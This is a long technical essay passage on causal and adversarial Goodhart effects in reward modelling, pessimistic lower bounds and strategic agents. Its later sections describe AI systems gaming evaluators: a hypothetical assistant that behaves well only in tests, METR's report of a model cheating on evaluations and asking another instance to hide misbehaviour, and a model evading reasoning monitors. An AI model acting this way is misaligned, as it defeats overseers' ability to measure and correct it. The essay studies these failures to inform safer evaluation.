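Manheim and Garrabrant remark that causal Goodhart does not require any uncertainty, which is true of the relation as it stood before the action. A developer with unlimited data would know the joint distribution of length and quality exactly, so the width of her uncertainty about it would be zero, but padding would still fail to raise quality.

She would still not know what padding does. If she knew that it leaves informativeness unchanged, she would predict a gain of zero. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the effect to mistaken or missing understanding of causes, or to a lack of foresight. A pessimist therefore has something to penalize, and the best defence of pessimism is that the width should include this ignorance. The standard error measures uncertainty about how length and quality vary together, but the chooser needs to know how quality would change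 if she changed length.

The difficulty is that the data put no limit on this second kind of uncertainty. Compare the world above with another, in which length itself improves answers:

V = 0.5L + e₃,

where e₃ is independent of L and has variance 1.5. Quality again has variance 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2, and its covariance with length is again 1. Since everything is normal, lengths and qualities have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. Padding by 2 units gains nothing in one and 1.0 in the other, and no number of recorded answers can tell the developer which world she is in.

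These are only two of the possibilities. If hidden factors can influence both length and quality, however strongly, the data are compatible with any effect of length, positive or negative. A pessimist who allowed for all of these effects would never change an answer, even when the change would improve it. To get a useful bound, she has to assume some limit on the hidden factors' influence. Statisticians then call the effect *partially identified*, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

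### Limiting the hidden factors

Kallus and Zhou (2018) built a method on such a limit in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*. Their main application is medicine, where records show which patients received a treatment and how they fared, but not everything that influenced the doctor's choice. A hidden factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome is called an unobserved *confounder*. Informativeness is such a confounder for length and quality.

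Kallus and Zhou use hormone replacement therapy to show the danger of relying on observational correlations. An observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%. In a parallel randomized trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because heart disease was more common among the women receiving it. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

Suppose we want to know how patients would do if all of them were treated. A standard estimate takes the treated patients and weights each one by 1/ẽ, where ẽ is the probability of treatment given the patient's recorded characteristics. Patients of a kind that doctors seldom treat then count for more, which corrects for their scarcity. But the true probability, e, may also depend on hidden factors related to the outcome. Kallus and Zhou assume that the true odds of treatment differ from the recorded odds by at most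 a factor Γ:

1/Γ ≤ [e/(1 − e)] / [ẽ/(1 − ẽ)] ≤ Γ.

Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and Γ = ∞ means no restriction. For example, if ẽ is 1/2 and Γ is 2, e lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and the correct weight lies between 1.5 and 3.

The method then compares each candidate policy with a baseline, such as current medical practice. For each policy, it finds the weights within these limits that make the policy look worst relative to the baseline, and it chooses the policy whose worst case is best. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes how the search for the weights simplifies to finding one cut-off point.

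To apply this to padding, call an answer long if its length is above average and good if its quality is above average. In the example, half the answers are long, two thirds of the long ones are good, and one third of the short ones are good. The worst case for a policy of writing long answers, with Γ = 2, gives every good long answer a weight of 1.5 and every bad one a weight of 3. The estimated share of good answers is then

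(2/3 × 1.5) / (2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 3) = 1/2.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of Γ and for a baseline policy of writing short answers. The last column is the lowest share for long answers minus the highest share for short ones.

| Γ | Long: lowest share good | Short: lowest share good | Short: highest share good | Guaranteed gain from long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 33% | 33 points |
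| 1.5 | 57% | 25% | 43% | 14 points |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 14% | 60% | −20 points |

A pessimistic chooser won't pad answers if the set is wide enough. She makes answers longer when Γ is below 2 and keeps them short when it is above 2. The threshold is the actual strength of the confounding, because good answers are twice as likely to be long as short, whereas answers in general are equally likely to be either.

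The method bounds the *difference* between the policies, and this affects which one is chosen. Comparing the two lower bounds separately would favour long answers in every row (67% against 33%, 57% against 25%, and so on), because the same hidden factor makes both policies' values uncertain, and widening both bounds leaves their order unchanged. Later papers use both kinds of rule. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives separate methods for maximizing a policy's worst-case value and its worst-case improvement. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) adjusts a policy step by step to raise the lower bound on its value, which in this example would favour long answers whatever Γ was.

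Separate lower bounds can work if the chooser starts from an existing answer and considers padding it. She can estimate how good natural answers of a given length are directly from the data, so only the padded version needs a causal allowance. If padding has a predicted gain of 1.0 and the allowance is larger, she leaves the answer alone. But she can't calculate the allowance from length alone, because a padded answer and a naturally long one can have the same length. She has to know how the answer was produced or use some other feature of the text.

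### Where the limit comes from

The records do not determine Γ, and adding more records does not narrow the range it produces. Kallus and Zhou prove that their policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error that shrinks with more data. The proof assumes that the baseline is among the policies considered and that the true weights lie within the chosen limits. In the example, someone who assumed Γ = 1.5 would calculate a guaranteed gain of 14 points when the true gain is zero.

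An analyst can choose Γ by comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones. For example, they can measure how much a patient's age or sex changes the odds of treatment, then judge whether an unrecorded factor could plausibly matter as much. This makes the choice of Γ easier to discuss, but Γ is still an assumption. The most important factor may be missing from the records because it is hard to measure, as informativeness is.

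A fixed Γ can also be too cautious, because it allows every patient's weight to be wrong in the worst direction at once. For cases where hidden factors affect only some patients, Kallus and Zhou offer an alternative that also limits the average error in the weights. In a partly simulated case study based on the hormone data, they report that ignoring the confounding led to harmful policies, while their method could improve on the baseline.

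If length really did improve answers, the table would contain the same numbers, and caution would lead a chooser with Γ = 3 to turn down a true gain of 33 points.

A randomized experiment on 200 answers can show whether padding improves quality more reliably than records of a million ordinary answers. Suppose the developer pads a random 100 of the 200 answers by 2 units and asks people to rate the quality of all 200. Quality has a variance of 2, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/100 + 2/100) = 0.2. A typical result would be a gain of about 0, give or take 0.4, which rules out the predicted gain of 1.0.

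Developers of language models can run such experiments more easily than doctors can, because editing a text takes little work and harms nobody. But the judges have to recognize quality. If length impresses them, the experiment will measure the effect of padding on their ratings, which may rise while V stays the same.

### Pessimism after the confounding has gone

*Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2022) studies offline reinforcement learning in which a hidden state influences both the recorded actions and the other recorded data. For instance, a doctor's choice of treatment may depend on a patient's mood or social circumstances, which the records omit. Lu and colleagues assume that the records contain enough indirect evidence about the hidden state to remove the confounding, whereas Kallus and Zhou limit its strength.

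This evidence comes from two kinds of variable, called *negative controls*. The first kind is related to the hidden state but does not directly affect the outcome. The second kind reflects the hidden state but is unaffected by the action. For the simplest policies in the paper, the previous observation is the first kind and the current observation is the second.

The padding example shows how this works. Suppose the data also contain Z, the number of sources the writer consulted, and W, the number of facts a checker finds in the answer. On a suitable scale, each equals X plus its own independent noise with variance 1. We look for a combination βL + γW that has the same covariance with L, and with Z, as quality does:

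2β + γ = 1,

β + γ = 1.

The solution is β = 0 and γ = 1, so the estimated effect of length is correctly zero. An ordinary regression of quality on L and W would give length a slope of 1/3, because W is a noisy measure of informativeness and only partly controls for it.

Lu and colleagues call a function like βL + γW a *bridge function*. Their algorithm estimates one for each policy and step, builds a confidence region around the estimates, and assigns each policy the lowest value in its region. It then picks the policy with the highest assigned value. The guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded sequences. As in Jin and colleagues' theorem, the data need to cover only what the best policy would do.

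In this algorithm, the bridge functions deal with confounding, and the pessimistic lower bound deals with sampling error and with policies that differ from those in the records. The lower bound does not protect against wrong assumptions about the negative controls. Suppose that writers who consult more sources also write more clearly, and that this raises the covariance of Z with quality from 1 to 1.5. The second equation becomes β + γ = 1.5, and the solution changes to β = −0.5 and γ = 2. The developer would now conclude that cutting 2 units of length improves an answer by 1.0. Because the equations still have a solution, she cannot detect the mistake from them, and more data would make her more confident in the wrong conclusion.

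### Causal reward models

Developers can correct a bad score instead of widening the bound around it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links reward hacking to models that are accurate on their training data but represent the causes of quality incorrectly. Several recent methods try to train reward models whose scores depend on the actual causes.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want the reward to stay the same when an irrelevant feature of the answer changes. For example, padding an answer should not change its reward. Testing this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, which they consider very hard to produce. They therefore use the weaker condition that the reward should be statistically independent of length. During training, they group answers by length and penalize the reward model when the distribution of its rewards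 differs between groups. The unconditional version applies this penalty to all answers together, and the conditional version applies it separately to preferred and rejected answers.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary for the invariance they want but doesn't guarantee it. In the padding example it isn't even necessary. If a reward model can measure informativeness exactly, the ideal reward is X, which ignores padding and has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. But X is correlated with length, so a strong enough penalty would rule it out and favour X − 0.5L, whose correlation with quality is only 0.5. Padding by 2 units lowers that reward by 1.0, which is undeserved, as was the bonus for length that the penalty removed. Their causal diagram avoids this problem by leaving out any shared cause of length and quality. The conditional version is less strict, since it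 lets rewards rise with length to the extent that preferred answers are longer.

They tested the method by training an 8-billion-parameter language model against the resulting reward models. In one test they planted a false cue, adding "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of cases and to the rejected answer in the rest. After training with a standard reward model, 92.7% of test prompts had the phrase in all 50 sampled responses. The unconditional version reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional version to 19.8%.

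The reduction may be smaller than it looks. A model that used the phrase in 97% of its responses, independently each time, would include it in all 50 responses to only 22% of prompts. The user's suggested answer was also correct in these prompts, so the phrase was true. The test shows that the method weakens a planted correlation, but not that it stops a model from flattering people who are wrong.

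Another test used product and film reviews in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as price. The table shows two of the nine results. Bias is the tendency to call a review positive because it mentions the concept, and its ideal value is zero. Accuracy is measured only on reviews that mention the concept.

| Reward model | Yelp, price: bias | Yelp, price: accuracy | IMDB, music: bias | IMDB, music: accuracy |
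|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.9 | 71.5% | 13.5 | 74.0% |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 99.0% | 2.9 | 55.7% |
| Unconditional | 6.9 | 98.4% | 9.5 | 88.4% |

On the Yelp reviews, removing the bias also made the model far more accurate. On the IMDB reviews, the version that removed most of the bias lost 18 points of accuracy, and the same happened with the other two IMDB concepts, to a similar or lesser degree. Both versions lowered the overall discrimination score from 0.121, one to 0.084 and the other to 0.058, but the conditional version did worse than the standard model on implicit gender bias. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between the versions to future work.

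Their method also requires the developer to name the irrelevant feature in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement by naming the relevant features instead. In its method, Crome, a language model lists what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one respect at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It is also trained on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties. Neither answer helps with that question, so differences in length or style should not affect the reward.

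Like the padding experiment, this adds examples in which somebody deliberately changed one thing. How much it helps depends on what else the reward model can detect. Suppose the model detects only length, and the developer adds one tied pair, differing by 2 units of padding, for every ordinary pair. The fitted slope falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Padding still raises the score, and the score now understates the quality of naturally long answers, because no single slope can be right for both. The added examples can fully correct the model only if it can also detect informativeness, which better explains why the longer answers in the ordinary pairs tended to win.

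With a 9-billion-parameter model that compares answers in pairs, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial examples, reached 82.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. In several other configurations, Crome fell slightly behind RRM on ordinary or difficult chat questions.

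The most relevant test for causal Goodhart is reWordBench, which makes changes that should not affect quality, such as paraphrasing an answer or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 such changes in the best configuration. But most of the sensitivity to these changes remained, since Crome's accuracy still fell by 19.8% from its level on the unaltered questions, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

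Srivastava and colleagues also used Crome for best-of-N sampling, with GPT-4 judging the chosen answers. Against a standard reward model, Crome's choice won 28.1% of comparisons and lost 13.9% at N = 4, and won 44.8% and lost 21.9% at N = 32. They take the consistent gains as evidence that Crome is robust to rare irrelevant features, which tend to appear when N is large. But at both values of N, Crome won about 67% of the comparisons that were not ties, so the larger margin at N = 32 came from fewer ties. Best-of-N sampling only selects among answers, so these results are limited evidence of what happens when training changes the answers themselves.

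*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a model to predict the prompt from the answer, on the idea that the prompt should be easy to recover from an answer that addresses the user's intention. Using the resulting score as an extra signal in reward model training raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model. Ordinary padding would do little to improve this score, but restating the question at the start of the answer might improve it a good deal. The method may therefore create a new correlation that fails once a language model learns to exploit it.

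## Adversarial Goodhart and optimizers that model the evaluator

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal knows that someone is choosing by the proxy and picks which options to offer accordingly. If the confidence intervals are wide enough to cover the proxy's error on every option the agent could produce, choosing by the lower bound protects against an adversary as well as against chance errors. But developers can check the intervals only on options they have seen, and an adversary has a reason to offer unfamiliar ones.

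### Blind and informed search

Suppose one in 10,000 of a language model's answers has a feature that makes the reward model overrate it by 10 points, enough to beat any answer without the feature. Best-of-N sampling finds such an answer with probability 0.16% when N is 16 and about 5% when N is 512. The language model's answers don't depend on the reward model, so the feature appears only by chance. An agent that knew about the feature could include it every time, even with N = 1. The reward model's record on ordinary answers would be the same in both cases, so the developer could not use it to detect the greater risk.

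Reinforcement learning lies somewhere in between. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, so it can make an error more common even if the language model has no representation of how the evaluator works. The model becomes strategic when it predicts how an evaluator will judge its answer and tailors the answer to that prediction. It can then exploit an evaluator that was not used in its training.

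Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, because their models were not powerful enough to carry out adversarial strategies. Consistent with this, when they optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. If the models had been identifying the reward model's weaknesses, one would expect the larger model to find more of them. However, a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence. Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could adopt adversarial strategies.

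### Campbell's law and cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant separate agents that act on goals of their own from agents whose goals the regulator has changed with an incentive.

The main case of adversarial Goodhart without incentives is named after Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator is used for decisions, the more people will corrupt it. The regulator's proxy is U = V + X, where V is the regulator's goal and X is error. The agent has a different goal, W, and learns which proxy the regulator will use. It then selects options with high W·X, and the regulator uses U to choose among them.

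Suppose W and X are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The agent discards every option where W·X is −1. In the remaining options, W and X are either both +1 or both −1, so W still averages zero and the agent has gained nothing yet. But the regulator prefers high scores, which favours options with X = +1. All of those now have W = +1, so the regulator's selection serves the agent's goal.

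This doesn't hurt the regulator if W and V don't conflict and X always has the same size. When errors vary in size, the agent's selection also makes the proxy noisier. Suppose V, W and X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent keeps only the options where W·X is above 1, about one in ten. These tend to have large errors, so the variance of X rises from 1 to about 2.3. The best straight-line forecast of true value then rises by 0.3 points for each extra point of score, instead of 0.5. Subtracting the same width from every option doesn't change which one a pessimist chooses.

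*Cobra effects* involve an incentive. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to kill them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the reward adds U to whatever the agent already wanted. The agent then changes another cause of the metric, one that the regulator never observed or that had always been constant. Before the reward, nobody bred cobras, so the number of dead cobras accurately measured how many wild ones people had killed.

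Pessimism can help here if the neglected cause is among the recorded features. In the Bayesian last layer, the weight on a feature that is zero in every record stays as uncertain as it was in the prior, so a plan to breed cobras would get a large penalty if the records had a column for bred cobras. The records probably wouldn't have that column, since nobody thought of breeding cobras until there was a reward for it.

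A cobra effect can also be *non-causal*, meaning that the agent responds to the incentive only by selecting. For example, a salesperson paid by forecast revenue may present only the customers with the highest forecasts. This worsens the regressional effect, because the forecasts that reach the manager are those most likely to be too high.

Training a language model on a reward is closer to the cobra effect, because the developer tries to make the model pursue U. Campbell's law applies to a model that already has another goal and knows how its developers will decide whether to use it.

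### A lower bound is another score to optimize

U(x) − b(x) gives each option a single number, just as U(x) does. An agent that wants the pessimist to choose its option will try to raise that number, which it can do by improving the option, inflating the score, or making the option look more certain.

The pessimist's guarantee doesn't depend on who proposed the options, but a single option that breaks the coverage condition can void it. Blind search finds such an option only by chance, while an informed agent can choose one deliberately. The guarantee also compares the winner only with other options on the list, so an agent that draws up the list can leave out the good ones without violating the guarantee.

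Suppose an agent can spend its time on improving an answer or on any of three manipulations, which raise the score without raising the true value. A manipulation may also make the answer look unusual, which adds to the width. If a manipulation takes h hours per point of score and each point adds w points of width, then under pessimism the agent needs h/(1 − w) hours to raise the lower bound by a point.

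| Action | Hours per point of score | Width added per point | Hours per point of lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the answer | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Manipulation P | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Manipulation Q | 2 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Manipulation R | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An agent with 12 hours gains 12 points of false score by using P when it faces a greedy chooser, and 4 points by using R when it faces a pessimist. Pessimism cuts the overstatement by two thirds, but the agent still does no useful work. Honest work would become the fastest way to win only if R added more than 0.25 points of width per point of score.

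A developer who tested the penalty on P and Q would conclude that it works. But an informed agent will use the manipulation that the penalty detects worst, so the penalty's effectiveness against that agent depends on how well it detects that one. If the width is ensemble disagreement, an error that all the judges share is a manipulation of type R, and it cannot be detected from their scores alone.

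The developer can try to keep the width secret. This may work against a person who submits one application, but a model trained to maximize the lower bound gets information about the width from every reward.

### Calibration when the search reacts to the scores

Suppose a developer tests her widths on 10,000 ordinary answers and finds that they cover the proxy error on 99% of them. An agent that can recognize the other 100 answers, and offers only answers like those, reduces the coverage to zero, even though the 99% figure was accurate for the ordinary answers she tested.

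Afrin and Shihab set out what a guarantee would need when the search reacts to earlier scores. They begin with the simpler case, where the generator draws K candidates from a fixed distribution and the chooser takes the one with the highest mean score. Let zₖ be the error in the mean score of candidate k. They assume that for every number λ, positive or negative,

E[exp(λzₖ)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2),

which means that the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. (Here λ is only a variable in the proof, not the degree of caution.) For any positive λ, the expected value of the largest error is then at most

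(log K)/λ + λv/2.

Choosing λ to minimize this gives √(2v log K). Apart from any constant error shared by all candidates, the winner's score therefore overstates its quality by at most this much on average. The expected loss compared with the best candidate is at most twice this bound. With v = 1, the bound on the overstatement is 2.6 for 32 candidates and 3.5 for 512, so the danger of blind search with well-behaved errors grows slowly with the number of candidates.

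Their result for adaptive search lets each proposal depend on all the earlier candidates and scores. The same limits hold if the errors remain *conditionally calibrated*:

E[exp(λzₖ) | history] ≤ exp(λ²v/2).

Averaging over all possible histories gives back the original assumption, so the rest of the proof goes through unchanged.

When λ is close to zero, the left side of the condition is about 1 + λm, where m is the expected error given the history, and the right side is about 1 + λ²v/2. The inequality can therefore hold for both small positive and small negative λ only if m is zero. So the history must give no clue to whether the next proposal will be overrated, but an agent that models the evaluator uses the history to find overrated proposals.

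Suppose the agent learns enough from each score to raise the expected error of its next proposal by 0.2. The expected error is then 6.2 by the 32nd proposal, where the limit is 2.6, and 102 by the 512th, where the limit is 3.5. Afrin and Shihab say that their result does not cover training in which the language model keeps changing along with the search. In their simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, the average errors never exceeded the limits. But the simulated errors did not depend on earlier scores, so this tested only the fixed case.

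Checking the size of the errors takes a lot of data, even for blind search. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the errors using 80 pairs of solutions to real mathematics problems. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for having only 80 pairs was about 0.61, so the certificate was not useful. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. The certificate is also valid only if later candidates come from the same distribution as those checked, but an agent can change its answers after the check.

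### Good behaviour while the data are gathered

An agent can also lower its width by behaving well whenever somebody is collecting data. Suppose a developer must choose between two assistants. One succeeds on 98% of 10,000 test tasks, but it recognizes tests and behaves worse in real use. The other succeeds on 95% of 100 test tasks and behaves the same everywhere. A pessimistic developer who sets each lower bound two standard errors below the test result gets 97.7% and 90.6%, and so picks the deceptive assistant, partly because it was tested on more tasks.

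More tests of the same kind would shrink the deceptive assistant's width further, but they would catch it only if it sometimes mistook a test for real use. If that happens once in 1,000 tests, 10,000 tests will produce about ten failures. If it happens once in 100,000, there is a 90% chance of no failures. The test results therefore put a bound on how often the assistant makes this mistake, but not on how badly it behaves when it correctly recognizes real use.

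A pessimist can correctly reply that her width should include the difference between tests and real use. But she cannot learn the size of that difference from any number of tests, for the same reason that the developer could not learn the effect of padding from records of ordinary answers.

### Evidence from recent models

Some current models do exploit the way evaluators score them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests the capabilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. It found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate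 depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The interval of 5 to 40 hours allows for sampling error when cheating counts as failure, and it comes nowhere near the estimate that results from counting the same attempts as successes. Subtracting a multiple of the standard error would not allow for this difference. (Somebody worried about dangerous capabilities would want an upper bound anyway, since underestimating the model is then the costly mistake.)

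METR used evidence from outside its own tests, namely benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account before publication, though METR reports that this changed none of its conclusions.

Cheating alone does not show that a model has a lasting goal of its own, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. But METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Judges in an ensemble that are copies of the agent might therefore cooperate with it, in addition to sharing its errors. METR (2026) now grades incidents, including cheating in its own evaluations, partly by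 the steps an agent took to avoid detection.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models might have learned to evade detection. A pessimist who calculates widths from test records would instead become more confident after a series of clean tests.

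Later evidence suggests that models have become more aware of being evaluated. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. The two models did about equally well on most alignment evaluations. He argues that equal results are worse news when models are harder to test. That seems right, though signs of awareness don't show that a model behaved differently because of it.

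In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including one in which models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to judge, and the researchers considered none of them useful. Human judgement avoids some of the flaws that a model can exploit in automatic scoring, but people can also be misled.

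The reason Gao and colleagues gave in 2022 for setting adversarial effects aside therefore no longer holds for the strongest models. METR measured performance on software tasks, so its results don't show whether Gao and colleagues' formulas for reward-model scores still hold.

### What pessimism still removes

Pessimism limits where an adversary can manipulate the score. Manipulating the score of a few extreme options is usually easier than manipulating the scores of many ordinary ones, because the evaluator has little data on the extremes. If the reward model can be wrong by 20 points on strange answers but by at most 2 on familiar ones, a width that rules out strange answers cuts the most an agent can gain by deception from 20 points to 2. This works even if the agent knows the rule exactly, because the answers it could exploit most are still ruled out.

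How much this helps depends on how wrong the reward model can be about familiar-looking answers. The experiments on penalizing unfamiliar answers don't settle this, because the language model that wrote the answers hadn't been trained against the penalty.

An agent that contributes to the data can also make its preferred options familiar. In the earlier two-feature example, answers with the second feature had a large width only because all 99 records had the first feature instead. If the agent supplies 99 harmless answers with the second feature, the two widths become equal, and the agent can then use that feature in a harmful answer.

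A lower bound also doesn't limit how often the agent can repeat a rare answer that passes. A developer can add a limit by capping how many times more probable any answer may become than it was under the original model. If one in a million of the original model's answers is seriously harmful, and no answer may become more than 100 times as probable, the chance of a seriously harmful answer is at most one in 10,000. This bound holds however well the agent understands the evaluator, provided the developer can enforce the cap and the original model was not itself strategic.

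### Predicting the agent's response

The chooser can set the width by working out how far an agent would go to influence the score, rather than estimating it from past records. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) treats the problem as a game between a jury and a contestant. The jury publishes a rule for accepting contestants. The contestant then changes its features to maximize its benefit minus the cost of the change. The jury looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after contestants respond.

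Suppose the basketball coach wants everyone who is at least 200 cm tall but sees only listed heights. Being accepted is worth 1 to a candidate, and each centimetre of exaggeration reduces that value by 0.2 because it risks embarrassment, so nobody will add more than 5 cm. If the coach accepts listed heights of at least 205 cm, candidates whose true height is 200 cm or more can get in, and anyone shorter would lose more than they gain by exaggerating enough to be accepted. Subtracting 5 cm from a listed height gives a lower bound on the true height, and this 5 cm margin comes from the candidates' incentives rather than from sampling error.

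The coach has to know the cost of exaggerating. If each centimetre costs only 0.1, candidates will add up to 10 cm, and people who are 195 cm tall will get in. He also turns away anyone between 200 and 205 cm who refuses to exaggerate. Hardt and colleagues give efficient, nearly optimal methods for certain kinds of cost, but they prove that for costs in general, finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable. For a language model, the developer would need to know which manipulations the model can find and how hard each one is, and a capable model may know more about this than she does.

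*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the data depend on the rule in use, without requiring a model of the agent's costs, and studies what happens when the chooser keeps retraining on the latest data. Suppose candidates exaggerate by 2 + εd centimetres when the coach deducts d. Each season he measures his new recruits and uses their average exaggeration as the next season's deduction. With ε = 0.5, the deduction goes from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5 and settles at 4, where it matches the exaggeration. With ε = 1.2, it goes from 0 to 2, 4.4 and 7.3 and grows without limit.

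Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the rule. For squared error, as here, that means ε must be below 1. Retraining then reaches a *stable* rule, which is the best fit to the data it produces, though another rule might have led to a better outcome. The proof assumes that a small change in the rule causes only a small change in the data, and that the data depend only on the current rule. An agent that behaves well for many rounds and then stops breaks both assumptions. Retraining also requires the coach to measure his recruits afterwards, but developers often have no accurate measurement of V to retrain on.

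### Worst cases and deferring to a mentor

Someone who can't predict the agent's response can list the possible responses and judge each option by its worst case. This works only if the list includes what the agent will do. A method that treats bad outcomes as unlikely can still be too optimistic, because the agent may be able to cause an outcome that was rare in the data. Suppose an option was worth 10 in 99.9% of past cases and 0 in the rest. The earlier formula −β log E[exp(−r/β)] values this option at 9.97 when β = 5 and at 3.45 when β = 1/2. If the agent can cause the bad outcome whenever it likes, the option may be worth 0. Only the full worst case gives a value of 0, but it gives the same value to every other option in which the agent could cause that outcome, even if the agent never would.

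Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this excess of caution by adding a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. Their agent is an idealized Bayesian that considers many possible models of the world. At each step it selects models from the most probable down until their total probability reaches a chosen level, then follows the plan whose worst case across those models is best. It can also let the mentor act instead. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. Under a further assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent also has a high probability of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before.

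This agent handles good behaviour during tests better than a method that sets its width by counting records. Suppose the agent assigns 98% probability to a model in which an assistant stays honest and 2% to one in which the assistant turns harmful after deployment. Both models predict perfect behaviour in tests, so 10,000 clean tests leave these probabilities unchanged. If the agent keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches 99%, it keeps both and declines to deploy the assistant. With a threshold of 90%, it drops the second model and deploys.

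To be safe, the agent has to keep enough models to include the true one. If the true model starts with probability p, there is a chance of at least 1 − δ that its probability never falls below δp. The agent can therefore leave out models with a total probability of less than δp. With p = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 0.05%, so it must keep more than 99.95% of the total. If the agent never considered the true model, then p = 0 and no level of pessimism gives any protection.

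The guarantee also depends on the mentor. If the mentor deploys the assistant and all goes well, the agent learns that deployment was safe in that situation. But if the assistant can deceive the mentor too, a guarantee of doing as well as the mentor offers little protection. The agent's calculations also far exceed what any real computer can do, so a developer would have to approximate them with learned models, and a strategic system could exploit those models' errors.

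## Telling the four failures apart in one system

Advice that depends on the variant is useful only if you can tell which variant is occurring, and one symptom can fit several. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of them. In their extremal example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, and the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it stops helping. In their causal example, described earlier, length is only correlated with informativeness. Either error could produce very long answers where people would prefer short ones, a problem Gao and colleagues had seen in other experiments. They also expected causal errors to look like regressional ones in their overoptimization curves, so the curves alone aren't enough to identify the variant.

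### Length bias under each variant

Suppose a developer optimizes answers against a reward model, gets very long ones, and wants to know why.

If the failure is regressional, long answers may score highest more often because the reward model's scores for them are noisier, even if it has no bias toward length. Suppose eight short and eight long answers are all equally good, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for the short ones and 3 for the long ones. A long answer then gets the highest score about 94% of the time.

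If the failure is extremal, extra explanation does improve answers up to, say, 400 words, and the training data contain nothing longer. Beyond 400 words, the reward model is extrapolating, and its scores start to diverge from answer quality.

In the causal case, the failure appears as soon as optimization begins. Padding a 100-word answer to 150 words raises its score without changing its quality, even though the data contain many 150-word answers.

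In the adversarial case, the language model writes long answers because it predicts that this evaluator will favour them. Any of the other three failures may explain why the evaluator favours length.

The table shows what five tests should find when only one variant is present.

| Test | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more data of the same kind | Bias shrinks | Bias mostly stays | Bias stays | Bias stays |
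| Label the selected outputs | Winners overrated, other long answers not | Overrated only beyond familiar lengths | Padded answers overrated at any length | New errors after each correction |
| Pad ordinary answers | Average score unchanged, spread grows | Score and quality both rise | Score rises, quality doesn't | Depends on the weakness exploited |
| Score with a different kind of evaluator | Gap varies at random | Gap opens beyond familiar lengths | Gap grows with padding | Gap may close as the agent learns the new evaluator |
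| Change the evaluator without retraining | Same behaviour | Same behaviour | Same behaviour | Behaviour may change |

### More data and fresh labels

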